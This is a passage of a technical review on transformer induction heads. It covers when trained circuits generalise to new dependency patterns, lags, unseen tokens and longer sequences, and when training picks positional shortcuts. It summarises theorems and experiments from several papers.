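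A second cause may be that the task defines the right answer as the token that followed the latest earlier copy of the current token. If the 12 tokens are equally common, a token near the end of a 60-token sequence has about five earlier copies, compared with fewer than two in a 20-token sequence. The longer test therefore needs a stronger preference for recent matches, which ALiBi's distance penalty provides at any length. The circuit in the convergence theorems averages over all the copies, so it would often choose the wrong token on this task, however sharp its attention is.

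## What happens when the dependency pattern or the vocabulary is new?

A trained induction head keeps the dependency pattern of its training data, so it can fail completely on data with another pattern. In the convergence theorems, the pattern is stored in the first layer's weights, which a test sequence can't change. Transformers can also learn to infer the pattern from context, but the papers that describe such circuits prove much less about training. With new tokens, the outcome depends on whether the model compares all tokens by one shared rule or learns a separate score for each.

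### The same chain at a different lag

Theorem 2 of Nichani and colleagues requires test sequences to have the same dependency graph as the training sequences, and a small example shows why. Suppose a head is trained on chains from the two-symbol prior, with repeat probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and is then tested on sequences where each token repeats the one two places back with probability 0.8. The transition matrix is still one from the prior, and only the lag has changed. The tokens at odd and even positions now form two separate chains that don't affect each other, so neighbouring tokens are independent given the matrix.

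The head still counts what came directly after earlier copies of the current token. After an A it finds A and B equally often, which is just the stationary distribution, so it predicts 0.5 for a token whose true probability is 0.8. A longer sequence only brings the prediction closer to 0.5. The loss is 0.69, the same as for a model that ignores the context, while a head that matched on the right lag would reach 0.50. (The error is also 0.3 if the answer depends on the last input token, as in the task of Nichani and colleagues, and only the dependencies inside the context change.)

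*What One Cannot, Two Can* shares first-layer scores between positions, but this makes no difference because the shared score is still higher for the previous token. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the first layer may hold a copy of the token two places back, but a head that selected only lag 1 in training doesn't use it. A head that had selected both lags would get the test chain right, because the previous two tokens include the parent whether it is at lag 1 or lag 2.

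Some new patterns do less damage. Suppose a head trained on chains is given a list of input–output pairs. Each input is drawn at random, and each output repeats its input with probability 0.8. Half of the earlier A's are inputs, which are followed by another A 80% of the time, and the rest are outputs, which are followed by an unrelated input. The head pools both groups and predicts another A with probability of about 0.65.

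The reverse change, from pairs to a chain, is less harmful. A head trained on pairs attends one place back from every even position, while the odd positions are roots and store an average of everything so far. On a chain, the even positions still provide correct evidence, and the odd ones mostly dilute it. With e^β = 100, the head predicts about 0.75 instead of 0.8, and the error disappears as β grows. Increasing β does not remove the chain-trained head's error, because that head gives full weight to pairs of unrelated tokens.

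### Heads that choose the lag

A model can handle several patterns if training makes it infer the pattern from each sequence. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) reverse the usual task by using the same transition matrix for every sequence and varying the lag, which they draw from a fixed set such as {1, 2, 3}. A sequence with lag 3 consists of three interleaved chains.

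The best predictor computes the probability of each lag given the sequence so far and averages the lags' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. It needs little data to identify the lag. With two symbols, a repeat probability of 0.8 and a true lag of 2, 20 transitions typically include 16 repeats at lag 2 and 10 at lag 1. The odds in favour of lag 2 over lag 1 are then 4^6, or about 4,000 to one.

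D'Angelo and colleagues construct a three-layer transformer that does something similar.

- In layer 1, each token attends to the earlier tokens at the candidate lags. The weight on each is proportional to the probability of a transition from that token to the current one, so the attention weights themselves record how well each lag explains the token.
- Layer 2 averages these records over the sequence. The records of neighbouring positions use overlapping slots, so with three candidate lags each head reads only every third position, and three heads cover them all.
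- Layer 3 attends to the one position per lag that could be the parent of the next token. The score of each is β times the average record for its lag. The output layer then applies the transition matrix to the token that this layer copies.

Instead of matching the current token, the last layer picks a distance, using evidence from the whole sequence.

In the two-symbol example with candidate lags 1 and 2, each lag's record is 0.5 whenever the two earlier tokens are equal. When they differ, the lag whose token equals the current token gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. The long-run averages are 0.59 for the true lag and 0.41 for the wrong one. With β = 100, the true lag gets e^18 times the weight of the wrong lag.

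### What is proved about the choice

The proof is less general than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says the mechanism converges to the maximum likelihood solution, which means picking the lag under which the sequence is most probable. The proof requires the average record to be highest for the true lag. D'Angelo and colleagues prove this inequality only when there are two candidate lags, when the tokens at all candidate lags are independent of each other, or when the records are not rescaled to add up to one (the softmax in layer 1 always rescales them). They leave the general case to future work. In simulations with 12 lags and 1,000 random transition matrices, the inequality always held.

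The circuit matches maximum likelihood only if both the sequence length and β grow. The evidence in a likelihood adds up with every token, but the third layer's score depends on an average. At a fixed β, the wrong lag in the example therefore keeps a relative weight of e^(−0.18β) however long the sequence is.

The results above do not cover training, for which the evidence is experimental. The experiments used five symbols and fresh sequences of 128 tokens. Trained three-layer transformers performed as well as the construction, and their attention patterns were nearly identical to the construction's in the first and third layers but somewhat different in the second. When D'Angelo and colleagues allowed only one head in the second layer, trained models did better than the one-head version of the construction, in a way the researchers could not interpret. Two-layer models failed with every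 combination of heads tried, but D'Angelo and colleagues do not prove that two layers are too few.

The circuit can also fail when a test sequence has a lag it hasn't learned. Suppose it has learned lags 1 and 2 with a repeat probability of 0.8, and the test sequence has lag 3. Lags 1 and 2 then have equally good records on average, so the choice between them is random. With a large β, the model still assigns probability 0.8 to repeating a token that has no bearing on the next one. Its loss is 0.92, which is worse than the ordinary induction head's 0.69.

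A new transition matrix can cause the same error. If the true lag is 2 but tokens repeat with probability 0.2, the average record falls to 0.41 for lag 2 and rises to 0.59 for lag 1, so the model selects the wrong lag. This circuit can handle a new lag but not new transition probabilities, the reverse of an ordinary induction head. Matching on the whole history up to the longest lag would handle both, but D'Angelo and colleagues point out that the data required grow exponentially with that lag. With five symbols and lags up to 3, there are 125 different histories to match.

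### A new graph in every context

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the whole dependency graph vary between contexts. Each context contains L complete example sequences of H tokens and one new sequence to predict. All of these sequences share one graph, in which each position after the first has a parent drawn at random from the earlier positions. The transition matrix is again fixed for the whole dataset. With H = 15 there are 14!, or about 87 billion, possible graphs, so a test graph almost certainly did not appear in training. But it still comes from the training distribution, like a newly drawn transition matrix in the earlier theorems.

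Two layers are enough for this task. In the construction, the first layer has one head per example, and together the heads collect the L tokens at position h. The second layer compares them with the tokens at an earlier position h' in the same examples. Its score for h' is the sum of log π(token at h | token at h') over the examples, which is the log-likelihood that h' is the parent of h. The softmax converts these scores into exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. Wei and colleagues prove that as L grows, all the attention goes to the true parent, provided that transition probabilities and symbol frequencies have a positive lower bound and that tokens depend on their parents.

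The number of examples needed to identify the parent depends on how often the other candidate positions agree with the token. With two symbols and a repeat probability of 0.8, ten examples typically give odds of 64 to 1 for the parent over an unrelated position. The odds are only about 5 to 1 over the parent's parent, which agrees with the token 68% of the time.

Their result on training covers only the first step. If the first layer is set by hand and the second layer's comparison matrix is zero, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the attention scores is at least as large for the true parent as for any other position. The reasoning is the same as in the first stage of the proof by Nichani and colleagues. But the theorem also assumes that the untrained model already predicts the long-run symbol frequencies for every input.

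In experiments, the learned comparison matrix came close to log π, apart from shifts that don't affect the softmax. Wei and colleagues then kept the first layer as constructed and varied the number of examples. The trained matrices stayed close to the Bayesian solution with more or fewer examples than in training, and those trained with few examples came closest.

### Sequences that mix lags

In the tasks so far, each position has one parent throughout a context. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies a task in which the lag is drawn separately for each token. Each sequence has its own proportions λ_1 to λ_m, and the next token depends on the token g places back with probability λ_g. The transition matrix is fixed, and the model has to infer the proportions.

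The exact Bayesian answer has no closed formula. Their three-layer construction instead carries out one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method for proportions that multiplies each one by an exponential of its gradient and rescales them to add up to one. Starting from equal proportions, the step gives

λ̂_g ∝ exp(β · average over i of π(s_i | s_(i−g)) / Σ_h π(s_i | s_(i−h))).

The selective head uses the same fraction to measure how well a lag explains a token, but the best β is different here. To choose a single lag, β should be as large as possible, but here that would give all the weight to the most common lag. In the two-symbol example with lags 1 and 2, a β of 17 works well for long sequences. When the true share of lag 2 is 0.7, 0.9 or 1, the estimates are 0.70, 0.89 and 0.96.

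D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that the one-step estimator is a first-order approximation of the Bayes-optimal predictor. The evidence that transformers learn this estimator is again experimental. Models trained from scratch matched the construction's predictions and attention patterns, and deeper models did about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

| Task | New in each context | Stored in the weights | Proved about training |
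|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed graph | Transition matrix | Graph | Convergence in a reduced model |
| One lag per sequence | Lag, from a known set | Transition matrix, set of lags | Nothing |
| Random graph | Parent of every position | Transition matrix | First gradient favours the true parent |
| Mixed lags | Proportions of the lags | Transition matrix, longest lag | Nothing |

Any guarantee for a new pattern in the last three tasks is therefore conditional on training having found the constructed circuit or something equivalent.

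### Tokens without trained weights

The model that Nichani and colleagues analyze can also fail on new tokens, because its second layer has a separate score for every pair of tokens. If the symbol D never occurs in training, its scores receive no gradient, and its score for matching itself stays at the tiny starting value β_0. When D is the current token, the head therefore attends almost evenly across the sequence and predicts the overall symbol frequencies. If A makes up a quarter of the sequence but follows D 80% of the time, the head gives A a probability of about 0.25 after D.

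The failure occurs in only one direction. If D has followed A earlier in the sequence and A is now the current token, the head finds the match and copies D correctly, because the read-out is fixed to the identity and passes on any symbol. This assumes the one-hot vectors have a spare entry for D, without which the model cannot take D as input.

Some of the other reduced models don't have this weakness. Chen and colleagues compare tokens with a fixed equality test and train one sharpness β for all tokens, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* also trains a single number. In these models, a new symbol with its own entry would match itself as well as any other symbol does. But this comes from the models' design rather than from training.

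Rare tokens are an intermediate case. When separate scores start to grow, each symbol's score grows at a rate proportional to the product of how often the symbol is the current token, how often it is a predecessor and how informative it is. If the input follows the chain, the score for a symbol that is ten times rarer but equally informative grows about 100 times more slowly. In the task of Nichani and colleagues, the last token is uniformly random, which reduces the slowdown to a factor of ten.

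### Abstract symbols

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi et al., 2023) proves a positive result about unseen symbols, though not for induction heads. Its tasks consist of templates with placeholders. In the simplest task, αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1, so AA and BB count as "same" and AB as "different". The model is then tested on strings such as CC and CD, whose symbols never occurred in training.

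For any finite set of such templates that don't overlap, they prove that a sufficiently wide one-layer transformer learns the task. With n training samples, the error on every string that fits a template is, with high probability, at most

C·√(log(1/δ)/n) + C·√(1/ρ),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure (apart from a term that shrinks exponentially with n) and ρ measures the diversity of the symbols. If training fills the placeholders of the same/different task uniformly from m symbols, ρ is m/2. The second term doesn't depend on n, so repeating the same few symbols millions of times does not give a small error bound. Making that term ten times smaller takes 100 times as many symbols.

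The result relies on attention, which compares the tokens within a string and therefore depends on which of them are equal. AA and BB have the same pattern, since both repeat one token. A fully connected network effectively measures the similarity of two strings by the number of positions at which they agree. AA matches neither BB nor BC at any position, so it is no closer to one than to the other. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols.

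However, only the final layer is trained, while the embeddings, attention and feed-forward weights keep their random starting values. In the limit of infinite width, this is a linear method applied to fixed random features. An induction head, by contrast, forms only if the attention weights change. The output is also a number, so the model never has to produce a symbol it hasn't seen.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove a negative result for attention-only models trained to copy a single input token. As the embedding dimension d goes to infinity, the loss on an unseen token does not start to fall when training begins, even though the training loss does. Early updates change the weights only in directions set by the embeddings of the training tokens. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of only 1/d, so when d is large, the updates barely change the model's output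 on the new token. The theorem covers only the very start of training, so the loss on unseen tokens may still fall later.

Adding b times the identity matrix to the weights that read and write token content, with one trainable number b per head, fixes the problem. Raising b improves copying for every token at once, so the loss on unseen tokens starts to fall too. Adding a similar term, a times the identity, to the weights that compare tokens reduced the data needed on several template tasks by about a factor of ten. In the notation of the induction-head proofs, a is a shared attention sharpness and b is an identity read-out. The reduced models therefore build in the copying step that, by this theorem, a large transformer does not begin to learn for unseen tokens.

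Real language models may acquire something similar. Some heads in pretrained GPT-2 have a strong diagonal in these weights. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch, adding the 288 extra parameters lowered its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small Wikipedia dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one.

### Copying in trained models

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained all the weights of two-layer transformers on a copying task. Each sequence of 64 tokens contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that occurred twice, surrounded by random filler. The frequencies of the 64 symbols followed a power law, so some were much rarer than others. In the test, all symbols were equally common and the repeated segment had 25 tokens. The test changed token frequencies and segment length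 but contained no new tokens.

For about the first 2,000 steps, the model learned only which symbols were common. Its error fell on data like the training data but not on the test data. Then both errors dropped abruptly as the induction head formed. A one-layer model never learned more than the symbol frequencies. In the trained two-layer model, the first layer attended to the previous position even in completely random sequences, and the combined weights that match tokens across the two layers developed a large diagonal, roughly a multiple of the identity plus noise. Training thus produced something close to the shared matching rule that the reduced models assume.

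The training segments had to be varied enough for models to learn the copying rule. When Song and colleagues drew them from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740, models failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps, and some memorised the segments instead.

Song and colleagues then tested pretrained language models. To find the induction heads, they ranked all attention heads by how well they followed a repeated block of 25 random tokens, then switched off the top 50 by setting their attention to zero. One task was to complete a sentence with one of two people's names, and another was to sort objects into three categories after seeing some examples. With ordinary names and labels, removing the induction heads barely reduced accuracy. When arbitrary symbols replaced the names or labels, removing them reduced accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads did. They suggest that the models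 can rely on memorised facts for the familiar prompts but need the induction heads for the unfamiliar ones.

Their results on school mathematics problems fit that explanation less well. They compared the original questions with a version built from 12 templates, which used random numbers and replaced the names and objects with strings of special characters. The table gives the share of correct answers for two of the models.

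| Model and questions | Intact | 150 induction heads removed | 150 random heads removed | 250 induction heads removed | 250 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 70B, symbols | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B, original | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 70B, symbols | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

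Removing 150 induction heads reduces Llama 3's accuracy proportionally more on unfamiliar questions than on the original ones, as expected, but the reverse is true for Llama 2. A likely reason, which Song and colleagues also propose, is that step-by-step solutions need copying to carry intermediate results forward, even when the questions are familiar.

In another experiment, Song and colleagues extracted a small set of directions from the weights of the induction heads (50 for GPT-2) and edited a quarter of all attention heads. Copying accuracy collapsed when those heads could no longer use these directions, but fell only slightly when they could use nothing else. The symbols in these tests had unusual roles but were made of characters for which the models already had trained vectors, so the tests did not cover entirely new tokens. A token with an untrained vector might have only a small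 component along the directions that the heads use for matching, and the heads could then miss its earlier occurrences even though they work well for every familiar token.

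## When does training choose a positional shortcut over an induction head?

Kawata and colleagues prove, for a small copying task, that training produces a positional shortcut when the layout of the training sequences is too regular. After one gradient step on each of two weight matrices, the model copies correctly in every new layout up to a maximum length if the distance between matching tokens varied enough in training, but fails on some new layouts if the distance varied too little. The variety needed depends mainly on how many different tokens the model has to match.

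### One task with two solutions

In each sequence, one of K special tokens, called the trigger, occurs twice. The token after the first trigger is the output, and the model has to predict it again after the second. The remaining tokens are random filler and include no triggers. With ℓ_1 filler tokens before the first trigger and ℓ_2 between the output and the second trigger, the output is at position ℓ_1 + 2 and the second trigger is at position T = ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + 3.

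In training, the two stretches of filler always have the same length, called the trigger spacing, which equals ℓ with probability q_ℓ. The answer is therefore always halfway, at position (T + 1)/2. With a spacing of 3, for example, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A model that links position 9 to position 5, position 11 to position 6 and so on gets every training sequence right without matching any tokens. An induction head also gets them all right, so training accuracy can't distinguish the two.

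In the test, ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 can differ. If ℓ_1 = 1 and ℓ_2 = 5, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is now at position 3, so the shortcut copies filler instead.

The shortcut exists only because the layout is regular. In the induction task of Han and colleagues, a token's earlier occurrences can be anywhere, so no rule that uses only positions can solve the task, whatever the positional encoding.

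The model has a single attention layer. The vector at each position contains one-hot encodings of the position number, the token and the previous token. The embedding thus does the job of an induction head's first layer, and training has to produce only the second. Training adjusts two matrices, both zero at the start. The value matrix turns the attended vectors into a prediction, and the key-query matrix computes the attention scores. Gradient descent takes one step on the value matrix and then one large step on the key-query matrix.

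### What the two steps write into the weights

With all weights at zero, each position gets an attention weight of 1/T. The output token is always somewhere in the context, so the first training step gives the value matrix a crude copying rule, by which each position raises the score of its own token and of the token before it. Positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3 then both raise the score of the correct output token, because the first holds that token and the second comes right after it.

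Moving attention to these two positions lowers the loss. In the second step, each training sequence therefore adds links from the features of the last position to the features of positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3, with a strength proportional to 1/T. Output and filler tokens change from one sequence to the next, so links that involve them are negligible when the vocabulary is large. If w is the trigger, four kinds of link remain:

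- from position T to positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3, which is the shortcut
- from the current token w to any position whose previous token is w, which is the induction head
- from the current token w to positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3, wherever the second trigger is
- from position T to any position that follows w.

The first two kinds largely decide the outcome. Only sequences with spacing ℓ add to the shortcut for length T(ℓ) = 2ℓ + 3, so over the whole training distribution its strength is

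q_ℓ / T(ℓ).

Sequences of every spacing add to the content link for w, but only if their trigger is w, which is true of one in K. Its strength is

(1/K) · Σ_ℓ q_ℓ / T(ℓ).

More spacings spread the positional signal over more links and leave the content signal whole. More triggers do the opposite. Since T(ℓ) is roughly proportional to ℓ, Kawata and colleagues summarise the comparison in the max-sum ratio,

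R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ).

The strongest shortcut link is about K·R times as strong as a content link. (Using ℓ instead of 2ℓ + 3 changes R by a factor of at most 1.5 for spacings of 3 or more.)

With a single spacing, R is 1. With spacings uniform on 3 to 8, the largest term is 1/3 and the six terms sum to 1.218, so R is 0.27.

Suppose there are two triggers and the test sequence has stretches of 1 and 5. The table gives the attention scores in units of the step size, including the leading terms of all four kinds of link.

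| Training spacings | Score of the answer (position 3) | Highest score of a wrong position |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| Uniform on 3 to 8 | 0.047 | 0.035 |

All the scores fall when training includes longer sequences, but the positional ones fall further. The large step size then multiplies the differences, and the softmax gives nearly all the attention to the position with the highest score. Kawata and colleagues trained this model on the two sets of spacings in the table, using two triggers and a vocabulary of 16. When the spacing was always 3, the strongest entry in the key-query matrix linked position 9 to position 5. When spacings ranged from 3 to 8, the positional links were weaker and the links between triggers dominated.

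### What the theorem decides

Theorem 5 of Kawata and colleagues uses the population loss. It states that there are two thresholds, ε_1 and ε_2, both of order 1/K. If R is below ε_1, the trained model gives the correct token the highest probability on every test sequence with T of at most L − 1, where L is a maximum length fixed in advance. If R is above ε_2, there are test sequences on which it fails. (A companion theorem proves the same for a large finite training set.)

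The proof also requires every training spacing to be at least 4, the number of triggers to grow more slowly than the cube root of the vocabulary size S, and training lengths to stay well below S/K².

The success half of the result covers every layout and every choice of filler, but the proof of the failure half constructs only one sequence. It takes the spacing with the strongest shortcut, keeps the total length from training, moves the first trigger, and fills all the gaps with copies of a single token u. The model attends to a filler position, so it predicts u. With only one filler token, there is no need to work out which of several the model would predict. A model above ε_2 could still be right on most sequences, including those of lengths that were rare in training.

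The theorem doesn't determine the outcome when the ratio is between ε_1 and ε_2, and the proof leaves a wide gap between them. Ignoring terms that vanish for a large vocabulary, its inequalities together give success when the ratio, computed from 2ℓ + 3, is below 0.4/(7K + 6) and failure when it is above 1.3/(0.2K − 7). For K = 100 triggers, these thresholds are 0.0006 and 0.1. With 41 triggers or fewer, the failure threshold exceeds 1 or doesn't exist. The ratio can't exceed 1, so the proof establishes no failures in that case. With 42 or more, the cube-root condition requires a vocabulary well above 74,000.

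This gap comes from loose inequalities. The link strengths suggest that the real transition is near R = 1/K, but this is an estimate from the leading terms, not part of the theorem.

The guarantee also covers only which token the model ranks first. The theorem limits the step size for the value matrix to order 1, which keeps the outputs tiny. With a vocabulary of 1,000 and training sequences of 25 tokens, the correct token would get a probability of roughly 0.00100004, compared with 0.001 for a uniform guess. The model would copy correctly if it always output its most likely token, but a bound on its cross-entropy loss would be barely better than the loss from uniform guessing.

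### Lengths and positions that training never used

Unlike the convergence theorems for the two-layer circuit, the theorem covers test sequences longer than any in training. Suppose all training spacings are between 4 and 10, so that training uses positions 1 to 23. In a test sequence of 60 tokens, the second trigger is at position 60. The weights that multiply this position's one-hot vector are still zero after training, so the position adds nothing to any score. The trigger token still activates the content link, which doesn't depend on position, so the model finds the answer at position 40 as easily as at position 10. The same reasoning applies to even total lengths, which never occur in training.

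Untrained lengths are easier in one respect, because the main shortcut has no link for them. The remaining risk is the link from the trigger itself to trained positions such as ℓ + 2, which acts at every length. Its strength relative to the content link is at most of order R.

The required step size depends on how long the training sequences are. The answer's score is proportional to the product of the two step sizes (with the first divided by S) and to (E[1/T])²/K, where E[1/T] is the average of 1/T over training. One factor of E[1/T] comes from the value matrix and the other from the second gradient. This score has to exceed its rivals by a sufficiently large multiple of log S, so the product of the step sizes must be at least of order

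S · K · log S / (E[1/T])².

Training on sequences twice as long therefore requires a product four times as large. The theorem's statement doesn't show this dependence because it requires a product large enough for every training length it allows.

The maximum test length L may be any fixed power of S. A lead of C log S gives each wrong position at most S^(−C) times the answer's weight, so a large enough C keeps their total weight small even across L positions. As in the retrieval theorem of Wang and colleagues, L must be known before training.

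This is possible because, in the model, untrained positions contribute exactly zero and the embedding supplies the previous token. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) shows what can happen without these two features. They trained a single attention head to copy the token just before the last one, on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. As in the previous-token test of Han and colleagues, the head performed well on longer sequences with RoPE but not with learned absolute position vectors. With the learned vectors, accuracy fell to about 0.07, close to chance, and the head kept attending to a fixed position inside the trained range.

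In Singh and colleagues' experiment, weight decay, which pulls unused weights toward zero, shrank the untrained vectors but didn't help, because finding the previous token involves no content to match. Zero weights at new positions are harmless in Kawata and colleagues' model only because it can use a content link instead. A full two-layer model with absolute positions would first have to find the previous token at those positions, which Singh and colleagues' head failed to do.

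### Why longer spacings help more than a wider range

The division by ℓ in the max-sum ratio gives short spacings extra influence. Each position in a short sequence starts with a larger share of the attention, so the sequence contributes more to the gradient. One very short spacing can therefore dominate the positional signal, even among many longer ones.

Suppose there are four triggers and the target is R ≤ 1/4. If spacings are uniform on 1 to n, then R = 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). This sum grows only logarithmically, so n must be at least 31 to meet the target. If the shortest spacing is 4 instead, a range of 4 to 10 is enough. With ten triggers and a target of R ≤ 1/10, the range must extend to 12,367 if it starts at 1, but only to 26 if it starts at 10.

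Longer sequences take more computation, however, because attention compares every pair of positions. Kawata and colleagues therefore look for the distribution with the smallest average ℓ² that satisfies R ≤ 1/K. In the solution, the probabilities of spacings 1 to K are proportional to 1, 2, …, K, so q_ℓ/ℓ is the same for every spacing. For four triggers, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

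| Training spacings | R | Average ℓ² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 | 9 |
| Uniform on 3 to 8 | 0.27 | 33 |
| Uniform on 1 to 31 | 0.25 | 336 |
| Uniform on 4 to 10 | 0.23 | 53 |
| Uniform on 20 to 24 | 0.22 | 486 |
| 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 10 |

A distribution needs at least K spacings to reach R ≤ 1/K, because the largest of m terms is at least 1/m of their sum. The optimal distribution uses exactly K.

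The optimal distribution is a guide to what a good training set looks like, but Theorem 5 doesn't cover it. The theorem requires spacings of at least 4, and with four triggers, 60% of the optimal distribution is on shorter ones. The constraint also sets the threshold at exactly 1/K, but the theorem gives only the threshold's order of magnitude. With the constants in the proof, four triggers would require at least 85 different spacings. Finally, using ℓ in place of 2ℓ + 3 is a poor approximation at such short spacings. With 2ℓ + 3, the ratio of the optimal distribution is 0.31, which is above the target.

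The cost measure also leaves out how many sequences training needs. Kawata and colleagues point out that another objective could lead to a different optimum.

*Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) provides some evidence that widening the range of training distances has diminishing returns in ordinary transformers. When the largest training distance was increased, models handled more unseen distances, but the gain was less than proportional. The models used RoPE, ALiBi or no positional encoding, so the max-sum ratio doesn't apply to them directly.

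### The experiments

Kawata and colleagues first tested the one-layer model, with step sizes of 1,000 for the value matrix and 10,000 for the key-query matrix. The value matrix's step size is far above the theorem's order-one limit. For every pair of shortest and longest spacings between 3 and 15, they trained a model on 8,192 sequences and tested it on 1,024 sequences with unequal stretches of filler.

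With the shortest spacing held fixed, accuracy on the test sequences tended to rise as the longest spacing increased. With more triggers, models needed a wider range of spacings to succeed. Both trends agree with the theory.

The errors followed the predicted links too. One type of error is to output the token halfway through the sequence, where the answer would have been in training. This was most common when the shortest and longest spacings were close together. The other is to output the token at the shortest training spacing plus 2, wherever the second trigger is. This error comes from the link between the trigger and trained positions, which is strongest for the shortest spacing when all spacings are equally likely. The theory predicts it mainly when there are few triggers, because each trigger's link to those positions weakens as K grows. Both errors became rarer as the range widened.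 (The counts include some correct answers, since a wrong position can hold the right token by chance.)

The test sequences had the same total lengths as the training sequences, with only the first trigger moved. This tests the shortcut directly but does not test the theorem's claim about new lengths.

The second experiment dropped most of the simplifications. It trained all the weights of a three-layer transformer with feed-forward networks jointly, using AdamW, a standard optimiser, on 32,768 sequences with 32 symbols and one trigger. The embedding no longer supplied the previous token, so the model had to learn to find it. The shortest spacing ranged from 4 to 20 and the longest from 4 to 40.

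Positions were still one-hot vectors. Accuracy on unequal stretches again rose with diversity and both types of error declined, but the transition was less sharp than in the one-layer model. Training stopped once accuracy on familiar layouts passed 90%, so the experiment shows which solution the model learns first, but not whether longer training would replace it.

### Other influences on the choice

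The theorem concerns absolute positions, and Kawata and colleagues leave relative encodings to future work. With relative encodings, the shortcut would have to take another form. The answer is ℓ + 1 places before the second trigger, so a head that used only relative distance could solve training data with one spacing but not with two. A deeper network might compute the total length and recover the original shortcut.

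The choice can also depend on the amount of data. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) study a single attention layer whose target depends on both positions and content. As the number of training examples per embedding dimension grows, the solution with the lowest training loss switches abruptly from positional to content-based. They identify the lowest-loss solution for a given dataset, whereas Kawata and colleagues follow the first gradient steps when two solutions both fit perfectly.

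Architecture also matters, at least in language models. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) examined how 22 open-weight models look up an item in a list, such as which box contains the hat. They tested for three mechanisms described in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025): retrieving by the item's place in the list, by the queried word, or by a stored pointer to the answer. They copied internal activations between paired prompts in which each mechanism leads to a different answer, to see which one determined the output.

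The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three mechanisms in all 13 models that use RoPE in every layer, while a content-based mechanism had the largest share in all nine models that vary the positional encoding between layers. A controlled comparison of models with 665 million parameters suggests that the encoding is one cause of this difference. Restricting every second layer's attention to nearby tokens did not shift retrieval toward content. Also removing RoPE from the layers with global attention lowered the ratio of positional to content-based retrieval to 0.14, compared with 0.30 in the standard RoPE model.

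Position here means an item's rank in the list, not a token's absolute position, so this is only loosely related to Kawata and colleagues' shortcut. Matching content is not always better. In the controlled comparison, the model with more content-based retrieval was better at finding several targets in a long text but worse at telling similar keys apart.

When the position to look up varies, though, matching by content works clearly better on longer inputs than counting positions. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained 12-layer RoPE transformers on two tasks with the same structure. In one, a number gives how many places to jump back, and in the other, a letter identifies the earlier pair to jump to. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy on sequences of up to 850 symbols, 53 times the training length, while the number model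 barely worked beyond its training length. GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, without step-by-step reasoning, showed the same pattern on one-jump versions of the tasks. At 100 symbols, all three scored below 0.1 with numbers and above 0.65 with letters.

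## What do layerwise training and reduced parameters do for the proofs?

Layerwise training and reduced parameters make the gradients simple enough to calculate and remove most of the other solutions that training could reach. A circuit that counts pairs makes the same predictions on a new chain regardless of the order in which its weights were trained. But the theorems show only that the simplified procedure builds this circuit, and training all the weights together might lead to a different solution. Fixing weights in advance affects predictions on new data more directly, because if training left a weight slightly off its ideal value, that could change them on an unfamiliar chain.

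The table compares five theorems, all for the population loss. The last, not yet discussed, comes from *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one that proved the retrieval theorem. Its model has six trainable parameters and takes a sequence of Gaussian numbers as input. One of the model's two outputs should copy the number two places before the last, and the other should act as an induction head of a given sharpness.

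| Source | Trained, in order | Fixed at solution values | Starting point | Steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | First-layer position scores, then second-layer token scores | Read-out, and zeros in all other blocks | Position scores at 0, token scores at β_0 times the identity | Order T² log T/(η_1β_0), then until e^β is about T^(1/12) | Cross-entropy |
| Chen and colleagues | Feature weights, then first-layer position scores, then β | Read-out and token comparison | Each head strongly prefers its own lag, β is tiny | Gradient flow in three stages | Cross-entropy |
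| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | Distance scores, then a_2 | Feed-forward network, read-out, other attention weights | Small a_2 | Finite, unspecified | Cross-entropy |
| Kawata and colleagues | Value matrix, then key-query matrix | Embedding that supplies the previous token | Both matrices at 0 | One for each matrix | Cross-entropy |
| Wang and colleagues | First-layer slope, then five second-layer numbers together | Each head uses only position or only content | All six numbers at the same small positive value | Gradient flow, with unlimited time for the first layer | Squared error |

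### Keeping the second layer weak

Freezing the second layer at a tiny β keeps its attention almost even throughout stage one, so the first-layer gradient continues to measure the dependence between tokens. If β grew at the same time, the benefit of attending to one token would depend on what every other position had stored. The proof that the parent has the strongest signal applies only when attention is nearly even.

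If both layers trained together from the same starting point, β would not stay small. None of the papers makes this calculation, but it follows from the same formulas. If β is a single trained number, it initially increases at the rate

dβ/dt = (1/ST) · Σ_i ḡ_i,

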